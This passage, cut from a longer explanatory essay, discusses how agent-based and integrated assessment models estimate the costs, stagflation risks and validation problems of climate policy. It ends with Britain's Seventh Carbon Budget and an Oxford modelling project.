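Some of the best evidence on whether demand lowers costs comes from the Second World War, when governments ordered weapons because they needed them, whatever the price. Baumgärtner and Farmer cite a study of that period which found that extra demand did lower costs, but that a simple time trend predicted them about equally well. The fast transition saves money in the long run either way. When Way and colleagues repeated their analysis with Moore's law, which assumes that costs fall with time rather than with production,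 it saved even more, because costs continued to fall after construction slowed. The case for subsidising early purchases to make later ones cheaper is less secure, because it depends on demand lowering costs.

Baumgärtner and Farmer also calculate that China is responsible for only 0.05% of the total fall in the cost of solar energy. They measure the fall in dollars, and because solar power was about 10,000 times more expensive in 1957, nearly all of the fall happened before China entered the market. Wright's law relates to percentage changes, which are better compared on a logarithmic scale. Chinese panels are about six times cheaper than those in protected markets such as Japan, and on that scale a sixfold fall is about a fifth of a 10,000-fold fall.

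### Unemployment, inflation and coal debts

Building an energy system that is cheaper in 2050 could still hurt the economy in the meantime. None of the 1,100 scenarios in the IPCC's latest assessment includes figures for unemployment, inflation or the state of the banks. To estimate these effects, Fierro and colleagues took energy pathways from WITCH, an IAM with 17 regions, and fed them into DSK, the agent-based model in which bankrupt firms can cause banks to fail.

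WITCH calculates a global carbon tax that keeps total emissions after 2020 within 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a 2 °C limit, or 500 billion for 1.5 °C. The tax starts in 2025 and rises by roughly 3–4% a year until the world reaches net zero. Fierro and colleagues combined WITCH's regions into one world economy and passed the tax, the energy prices and the mix of technologies to DSK. They ran DSK 300 times for each target and for a baseline with current policies.

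Both targets lead to temporary *stagflation*, a combination of high unemployment and high inflation, mainly in the 2020s. Firms in the model pass the full increase in energy costs on to customers and keep their profit margins, so workers can buy less with their wages. The income that workers lose goes to the government and to the owners of clean power companies, who save more of it than workers would. Total spending therefore falls, and firms need fewer workers.

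Coal companies suffer most. They have to pay the tax and maintain power stations they use less and less. About 10% of their debt goes into default on the 2 °C path and 20% on the 1.5 °C path. Oil and gas companies are only slightly affected.

In these runs the government keeps the revenue from the carbon tax. Fierro and colleagues also tried paying it out to households on the 1.5 °C path. The payments greatly reduced unemployment in the 2020s. Public debt hardly changed, because avoiding a deep recession protected other tax revenue and reduced spending on unemployment benefits. By the 2030s, emissions have fallen so far that much less revenue is left to distribute, and lower interest rates become more effective. Unemployment over the two decades is lowest when the government returns most of the revenue and the central bank responds strongly to unemployment. The central bank's response may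 be harder in reality than in the model, because low interest rates in DSK cannot raise people's expectations of inflation, as they might in reality.

The study leaves out climate damage, so it shows what the policies cost but not the harm they prevent. Results pass only from WITCH to DSK. A recession in DSK reduces energy demand, but the carbon tax stays at the level WITCH calculated, although a lower one might then meet the target. The link also produces an odd boom before 2020. No global carbon tax was introduced in 2025, and real investors did not expect one, but investors in WITCH foresee one and start building clean power stations early, which creates jobs in DSK.

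### An Italian test and an equilibrium model

*Testing climate NGFS scenarios through the lens of a large-scale ABM* (Catalano, Di Domenico and Riccetti, 2026) finds a milder downturn. It uses an agent-based model of Italy, with firms, households and trade between industries drawn from official statistics. Three of the central banks' scenarios provide the carbon price, the pace of electrification and a trend in labour productivity that includes gradual climate damage. The shift from fossil to renewable electricity then depends on firms in the model.

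In the Net Zero scenario, Italian GDP is about 1% lower in the short term, and inflation rises moderately. The loss disappears if the government spends the carbon revenue on public services. If it uses the money to support green energy instead, emissions fall faster at first and growth is higher in the long run. Even without such support, the economy eventually grows faster in the Net Zero scenario, mainly because of investment in renewable energy. But Catalano and colleagues find that the carbon price in the scenario may be too low to bring Italy itself to net zero. The central banks' models may therefore understate the carbon price needed to reach the target.

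In both agent-based studies, the short-run cost depends largely on how the carbon tax revenue is used, but the downturn is worse in one than in the other. A model of one country also cannot show what would happen if every country taxed carbon at once.

Short-run costs also appear in a model with none of DSK's rules of thumb. In Sarkis (2026), *Climate Policy and the Energy Transition*, markets are perfectly competitive and households plan ahead. Fossil fuel use can fall immediately, but renewable capacity takes time to build, so a sudden limit on emissions leaves the economy short of energy. Phasing in the limit improves welfare by 2.26 percentage points when it covers both firms and households, and by 5.06 points when it covers only firms. Subsidies for renewable energy reduce the cost of a sudden limit but do not remove it.

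This usefully supports the agent-based results because it does not rely on firms failing to foresee a tax. But Sarkis leaves out people's decisions about work, so the model cannot confirm the rise in unemployment.

### A long-run saving and a short-run loss

The forecasts of cheap energy and the simulations of stagflation measure different things. Way and colleagues add up the cost of equipment, fuel and grids. A carbon tax moves money from one group to another, so it is not a cost of this kind, but it can still cause a recession.

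Suppose a coal plant produces electricity for $60 per megawatt-hour and emits one tonne of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour, while a solar farm produces it for $44. As long as the grid still needs some coal power, a tax of $100 a tonne raises the market price from $60 to $160. Producing the electricity takes no more labour or fuel than before, so the engineering cost is unchanged. But customers pay $100 more for each megawatt-hour, and the solar farm's margin rises from $16 to $116. Once solar farms and storage have replaced the last coal plants, the price can fall below $60.

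The loss from a badly managed transition could be similar in size to the saving from a fast one. If a badly managed transition reduced world output of $130 trillion by 1% for five years, the loss would be $6.5 trillion. Way and colleagues expect a fast transition to save $5 trillion at a discount rate of 5%, or $12 trillion at 1.4%. Workers and coal companies lose in the first few years, while most of the saving goes to people who buy energy decades later.

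Sarkis's case for gradual limits and the finding that a fast transition is cheaper than a slow one are both compatible with a policy that starts soon and tightens steadily. The sudden limit in Sarkis's model takes effect at once, whereas even the Fast Transition takes decades, and solar, wind and batteries grow somewhat more slowly in it than they have in the past. Technology also improves at a fixed pace in Sarkis's model, so building early does not make later construction cheaper.

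### Linking the models

No single model in these studies covers both the falling cost of technology and the effects on jobs and banks. Filatova, Akkerman and colleagues (2025) argue in *The power of bridging decision scales* for linking existing models instead of building one that covers everything. Besides IAMs and agent-based models, they would include *computable general equilibrium* models, which calculate prices and output for many industries at once and can cover more than 60 sectors and hundreds of regions.

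In a *soft* link, such as the one between WITCH and DSK, researchers run one model and give its results to another. In a *hard* link, the models exchange results in both directions as they run. Fierro and colleagues see a hard link as the natural next step, which would let a recession in DSK change the carbon tax in WITCH. Researchers would still have to reconcile WITCH's far-sighted investors with DSK's short-sighted firms.

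Modellers can also put technology forecasts directly into an agent-based model. In *Agent-based macroeconomics for the UK's Seventh Carbon Budget*, Youngman, Lopes Alves and colleagues (2026) plan to do this with Wright's law, so that costs fall as firms and households in the model adopt clean technology. Their first simulations instead take their assumptions about investment and technological change from the government's climate advisers.

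Voters may also end a climate policy before it has paid for itself, so the long-run saving may never arrive. Di Benedetto, Lackner and colleagues are adding public opinion to the version of DSK with elections (*Integrating public opinion and political dynamics into (agent-based) integrated assessment modelling*, 2026). With this addition, climate policy can win votes as well as lose them, because it strengthens green industries that promote concern about the climate.

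## How well tested are agent-based models, and who uses them?

Adding voters and public opinion to an agent-based model requires rules for how they behave, and each rule could be wrong. Modellers can test a model by checking whether it reproduces familiar economic patterns, estimating its parameters from data, or using it to forecast data not used to fit it. Until a few years ago, builders of macroeconomic agent-based models relied mostly on the first test, which is the easiest to pass.

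### Why an optimal policy is hard to test

Barrage and Nordhaus calculated DICE's optimal path as a recommendation to governments, not a forecast, so the model would not be refuted if the world cut emissions by far less. Economists can test parts of the model by comparing its temperature equations with those of larger climate models, or by entering the policies that governments adopted and checking whether it reproduces actual emissions. But they cannot observe whether the optimal path leads to higher welfare than all the others, which is the main result, because the world will follow only one path.

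An ABM takes policy as given and simulates what happens next, so its builders can start it in the past and compare the simulation with the historical record. Central banks have long tested their DSGE models the same way, because those models also forecast an economy under existing policy.

### Matching patterns and estimating parameters

Economists call well-established regularities *stylised facts*. For example, investment rises and falls more sharply than output, and most firms are small while a few are very large. If a simulated economy has neither property, something is wrong with its rules. Reproducing these facts is much weaker evidence that the rules are right, because very different rules can produce the same pattern, and modellers who know the pattern in advance can adjust the rules until it appears. Robalino and Lempert's simulations, for instance, matched the past but produced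 widely different projections of future emissions.

Estimating parameters uses the data more fully. Statisticians usually start with a formula for the probability of the observed data under each possible parameter value. An ABM has no usable formula of this kind, because chance events make every run different and there are far too many possible histories to add up. *Simulation-based inference* uses the model's own runs instead. In its simplest form, the computer draws parameter values from a plausible range, runs the model, and keeps the values if

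distance(simulated data, real data) < ε

where ε is the largest mismatch the modeller will accept. The surviving values show which parameters are compatible with the data, and how uncertain they remain.

Suppose workers lose their jobs at a rate of s per quarter and unemployed people find work at a rate of f. Unemployment settles at s / (s + f). If s is 2%, actual unemployment is 5% and the modeller accepts simulated rates from 4.5% to 5.5%, only values of f between 34% and 42% fit. With trial values spread evenly from 10% to 90%, the modeller rejects nine runs out of ten. The share of rejected runs grows quickly with the number of parameters, so newer methods train a neural network on all the runs, including the poor matches, to infer which parameters probably produced a given result.

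If s is also unknown, at least two quite different labour markets fit the example equally well, and no method can distinguish them from the data alone.

| | Slow labour market | Fast labour market |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lose their job each quarter | 2% | 4% |
| Unemployed people who find work each quarter | 38% | 76% |
| Unemployment | 5% | 5% |
| Unemployment if a climate policy adds one percentage point to job losses | 7.3% | 6.2% |

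Both versions reproduce the past perfectly but predict different effects from the policy. Data on how long people stay unemployed would distinguish between them, which is why detailed surveys are valuable to ABM builders.

### The forecasting contests

To forecast unseen data, a modeller picks a date in the past, estimates the model using only earlier data, and forecasts the next few quarters. The modeller then moves the date forward and repeats the exercise. The usual score is the root mean square error:

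RMSE = √(average of (forecast − outcome)²)

Squaring the errors gives extra weight to large misses. A model that is wrong by 1, 1 and 4 percentage points scores 2.4, while one that is wrong by 2 points every time scores 2.0, although the average miss is the same.

Researchers usually compare the forecasts of agent-based models with those of DSGE models and *vector autoregressions*, statistical models that forecast several variables from their recent values. Vector autoregressions contain almost no economic theory, but their short-term forecasts are hard to improve on because the economy usually changes little from one quarter to the next.

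In 2023 Sebastian Poledna, Michael Miess, Cars Hommes and Katrin Rabitsch published *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, which describes an ABM of Austria with millions of agents. They built its population of households and firms from national accounts, census data and tables of trade between industries. They forecast variables such as GDP and inflation up to three years ahead, and found that the ABM's forecasts were competitive with those of a vector autoregression and a DSGE model. The ABM can also forecast individual industries, which a small statistical model cannot do. Researchers at the Bank of Canada have since adapted the model to Canada.

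Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, extended it to all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They added housing markets, a more detailed credit market and households that differ in income, wealth and spending. They estimated the model for each country with a form of simulation-based inference and again tested it on data not used in the estimation. Summarizing the field, they write that ABM forecasts have in some cases matched or beaten those of standard models.

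That is an achievement for a method whose critics once said it did not go beyond a proof of concept, but it is a modest claim. Researchers at the University of Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET Oxford), where Wiese's team built its model, describe this class of model as "in its infancy" and say it has the potential to rival DSGE forecasts. The evidence for a three-year forecast is also weaker than it looks, because ten years of quarterly data allow dozens of overlapping forecasts but contain only three separate three-year periods. Testing 38 countries helps, but less than 38 independent tests would, because recessions tend to hit many countries at once.

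### From three years to seventy-five

A model's accuracy over a few quarters is weak evidence that it will be accurate to the end of the century. Suppose a model overstates growth by 0.2 percentage points a year. After three years, its forecast of output is 0.6% too high, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. After 75 years, it is 16% too high. The largest losses in DSK come from damage that slows growth year after year, and this kind of effect is the hardest to detect in a short forecasting test.

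The forecasting contests also cover economies that had warmed only slightly and had no strict climate policy. A model can forecast Austrian GDP well with a poor rule for how firms respond to extreme heat, or with no such rule. The Austrian model's success also does not validate DSK, whose builders have tested it mainly against stylised facts.

The lockdowns of 2020 offer somewhat better evidence about unfamiliar shocks. According to *Complexity economics insights for the Seventh Carbon Budget* (Youngman, Barbrook-Johnson and colleagues, 2025), researchers at INET Oxford predicted the effect of the lockdowns on the British economy as early as May 2020. No economy had experienced anything similar, so extending past trends would not have worked. But the forecasters already knew which activities the lockdown had stopped, and they needed to look only a few months ahead. Someone forecasting the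 economic effects of 3 °C of warming has to estimate the initial shock as well as its consequences.

### Parameters, rules and code

Critics object that an ABM has so many parameters that its builders can make it fit anything. The Oxford team replies that most of the parameter values come directly from surveys and national accounts. In their plan for a British version, Youngman and colleagues use simulation-based inference only for a small subset of parameters that are difficult to obtain from real-world data. This is a good answer for measured quantities such as a household's income or a firm's debts, but it is less convincing for behaviour, because a survey of what people earn and spend does not show how they would respond to a policy that does not yet exist.

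The rules of behaviour therefore attract the most criticism. Modellers can base some of them on evidence. For example, studies have found that solar panels and heat pumps spread through social networks, with uptake accelerating around local hotspots, and Youngman and colleagues plan to link simulated households so that neighbours influence one another's purchases. But such evidence exists for only a few of the decisions in a model of a whole economy.

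Lucas's objection to fixed rules applies even to those that fit past behaviour well. In one of his examples, past data showed high inflation alongside low unemployment, which suggested that a government could raise employment by tolerating higher inflation. But once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and the extra jobs disappear, so the relationship breaks down when a government tries to exploit it. This argument, known as the *Lucas critique*, persuaded many macroeconomists to build models from tastes and technology, which they assume policy does not change, and to let people in the models work out their best response to each new policy. DSGE models grew out of this programme.

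ABM builders reply that assuming a perfect response is no safer. Real households do not work out the best choice, and they may keep a habit for years after it has stopped making sense. Agents in an ABM can also learn, or switch rules when the old one performs badly. Both points are fair, but the learning rules need evidence too. Ordinary forecasting contests provide little of it because policy barely changes in most quarters. A more demanding test would be to estimate a model on data from before a carbon tax or subsidy, then forecast what firms did afterwards.

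Critics also complain that outsiders cannot follow what such a large program is doing. Wiese and colleagues built their model on a platform that lets other researchers assemble, run and compare alternative versions. A determined critic can find mistakes in open code, but the interactions of a million agents are still hard to understand.

### Explanations instead of projections

*Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* goes further and proposes that modellers stop treating long-range projections as findings. The argument concerns models of power stations, fuels and grids, but much of it applies to ABMs. A projection for 2050 cannot be tested before 2050, and adding detail does not make it more reliable. If a model has 15 independent uncertain inputs that follow bell curves, there is an even chance that at least one will be more than two standard deviations from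 its central value. With 250 inputs, there is an even chance that at least one will be more than three standard deviations away. So the more uncertain inputs a model has, the less well its central scenario represents the likely future. Complex models also have more bugs and take longer to run, which leaves less time for exploring alternatives.

The proposed remedy is to use a model to find explanations that people can check without it. Suppose a policy protecting investors from risk leads to 20–50% more wind power in a set of simulations. The useful finding is that lower risk reduces interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to finance. The percentage is a fact about the model, but economists can test this mechanism against lending data, and bankers or local planners can dispute it without seeing the code.

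Some results from ABMs can already be tested this way. The stagflation that Fierro and colleagues found after a rapid rise in carbon taxes depends on firms passing the whole increase in energy costs on to customers. Economists can check that assumption against how firms set prices when gas became expensive in 2022, without waiting for a global carbon tax. But a government also needs to know how large an effect will be, because a 2-point rise in unemployment may call for very different policies from a 0.2-point rise, even if both have the same explanation.

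### Britain's Seventh Carbon Budget

The British government recently had a chance to use an ABM in a major climate decision. Under the Climate Change Act of 2008, it sets legally binding five-year limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, about 12 years in advance, after taking advice from the independent Climate Change Committee. The seventh budget covers 2038–2042, and the energy department wanted better evidence on how it would affect growth, jobs, inflation and households with different incomes.

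A team led by Doyne Farmer, who also led the 2015 call for a third wave, began a 12-month project with the department in July 2025 (INET Oxford, 2025). The project was new mainly in its method and in the plan to produce a macroeconomic assessment of a carbon budget with the department itself. Youngman and colleagues wrote that this would be the first carbon budget with such an assessment, covering effects on growth, employment, inflation and inequality. However, Cambridge Econometrics' *Delivering the UK's carbon targets by 2050 will involve structural shifts* refers to the consultancy's earlier estimates of the macroeconomic effects of the Sixth Carbon Budget.

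For previous budgets, the department had used UK TIMES, a model that finds the cheapest route to net zero within practical limits. In their 2025 briefing, Youngman and colleagues call the model valuable but say the cheapest route may rely on imports where domestic production would create more jobs, or direct subsidies to rich households because they emit more. The model may also use fixed estimates of technology costs, even though those costs would fall if more people bought the technology. They hoped the ABM would complement UK TIMES by exploring these effects.

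The team planned three stages. It would first build a simulated British economy from household surveys. It would then impose the investment and technological change that the Climate Change Committee expected, for example by making simulated firms and households spend more on green equipment, or by having the government subsidise them. The model would generate its own path for technology only in the last stage.

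The second stage was a sensible shortcut, given the deadline, but it limited what the results could show. The simulations assume the committee's investment figures are correct, so they cannot test whether the budget is affordable or technically realistic. They can only estimate how that spending affects the rest of the economy. Forcing firms to invest also sidesteps the Lucas critique, although expectations are central to this policy. The government announces a carbon budget 12 years early so that investors will change their plans before it takes effect. The model also had no bond market, so borrowing costs would not automatically rise with public debt, and the team had to keep debt within a realistic range by other means.

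The project's own account, the Agile Initiative's *How can we assess the macroeconomic and inequality impacts of Carbon Budgets?*, describes how far it got.

| Planned | Position when the project ended in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| A simulated British economy based on household data | Developed, but the team was still checking the household data |
| Effects on growth, inflation and employment | Preliminary results: the budget could support growth, with little effect on inflation or unemployment |
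| Effects on households with different incomes and wealth | Much less work than planned, because the government's attention had moved to growth |

The third row is the greatest loss, because following many different households is the clearest advantage an ABM has over a model with a representative agent, and the project largely gave it up. The 2025 briefing's evidence on inequality comes instead from a French study that linked a model of the whole economy to a simulation of 10,000 households. The study found that carbon taxes take a larger share of income from poorer households unless the government returns the revenue.

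### Which evidence supported the decision

The government published its proposal and a 137-page impact assessment on 2 June 2026. The proposal limits emissions to 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over the five years, which puts them about 87% below their 1990 level by 2040. The Climate Change Committee had recommended this limit in early 2025, before the Oxford project began, so the ABM had no part in producing the number, though its results might in principle have persuaded ministers to reject it. In a written statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the energy secretary justified the limit by citing protection from volatile fuel markets, the benefits of clean energy for jobs, health and nature, and consistency with the 1.5 °C goal. The budget became law on 24 June, according to the Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026).

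The impact assessment uses a conventional cost-benefit calculation. Evans (2026) explains in *Q&A* that it compares the chosen level with abandoning net zero and finds a net benefit of £865 billion by 2050. The largest item is £1,495 billion of avoided climate damage, without which the policy has a net cost of £630 billion. If officials used the government's usual target-based carbon values, that £1,495 billion depends on neither a damage function nor an ABM, and is not independent proof that the target is worth meeting.

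The assessment puts the net cost of the investment at 1.2% of GDP a year, with a range of 0.8–1.6%, compared with the Climate Change Committee's 0.2%. One reason for the gap is that the government expects smaller changes in diet and flying, and so needs more of the expensive technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air. The other is that the committee expects technology to become cheaper faster. Recent government analysis assumed that electric cars would never cost less to buy than petrol cars, but according to Evans they already do, on average. The assessment also omits feedback loops that could make technology cheaper faster than expected, one of the effects the Oxford team had hoped to add.

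The assessment also treats uncertainty in a traditional way. Officials varied fuel prices and technology costs and tried pathways with fewer heat pumps, fewer electric cars or less carbon capture. Their high case for gas reached about 110 pence per therm, but war with Iran had disrupted supplies, and the market price was already above that, at 115 pence, when the assessment came out. This mistake did not undermine the decision, because higher fuel prices increase the budget's net benefit, which reaches £1,035 billion in the high case.

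The assessment says that investment in clean energy has the "potential to generate positive impacts on GDP over time", which agrees with the ABM's preliminary results but is much vaguer than a forecast. According to the Agile Initiative, the assessment cites the project's policy briefing three times, and the team reported that its discussions with officials strongly informed the macroeconomic analysis. However, the policy briefing that INET Oxford lists for the project dates from December 2025 and contains no results from the British model, with preliminary findings due in 2026, so the assessment's citations don't show that it relied on the simulations.

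The models behind the decision were mostly of the older kind. The Climate Change Committee's pathway drew on BID3, a detailed electricity model whose supplier describes the work on its page *Climate Change Committee* (AFRY, 2025). UK TIMES probably shaped the department's own pathways, as it had shaped those for earlier budgets. Both models are useful for deciding which power stations and heating systems to build, but neither simulates unemployment or a banking crisis.

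The Oxford project had more success introducing civil servants to agent-based modelling. Three seminars for the energy department each attracted more than 100 people, and a fourth, for analysts and scientists across government, drew about 500 and led to a new network on the method. The department also paid £18,000 to extend the secondment of one of its analysts to Oxford. The team has not finished validating the model and is looking for funding for another year.
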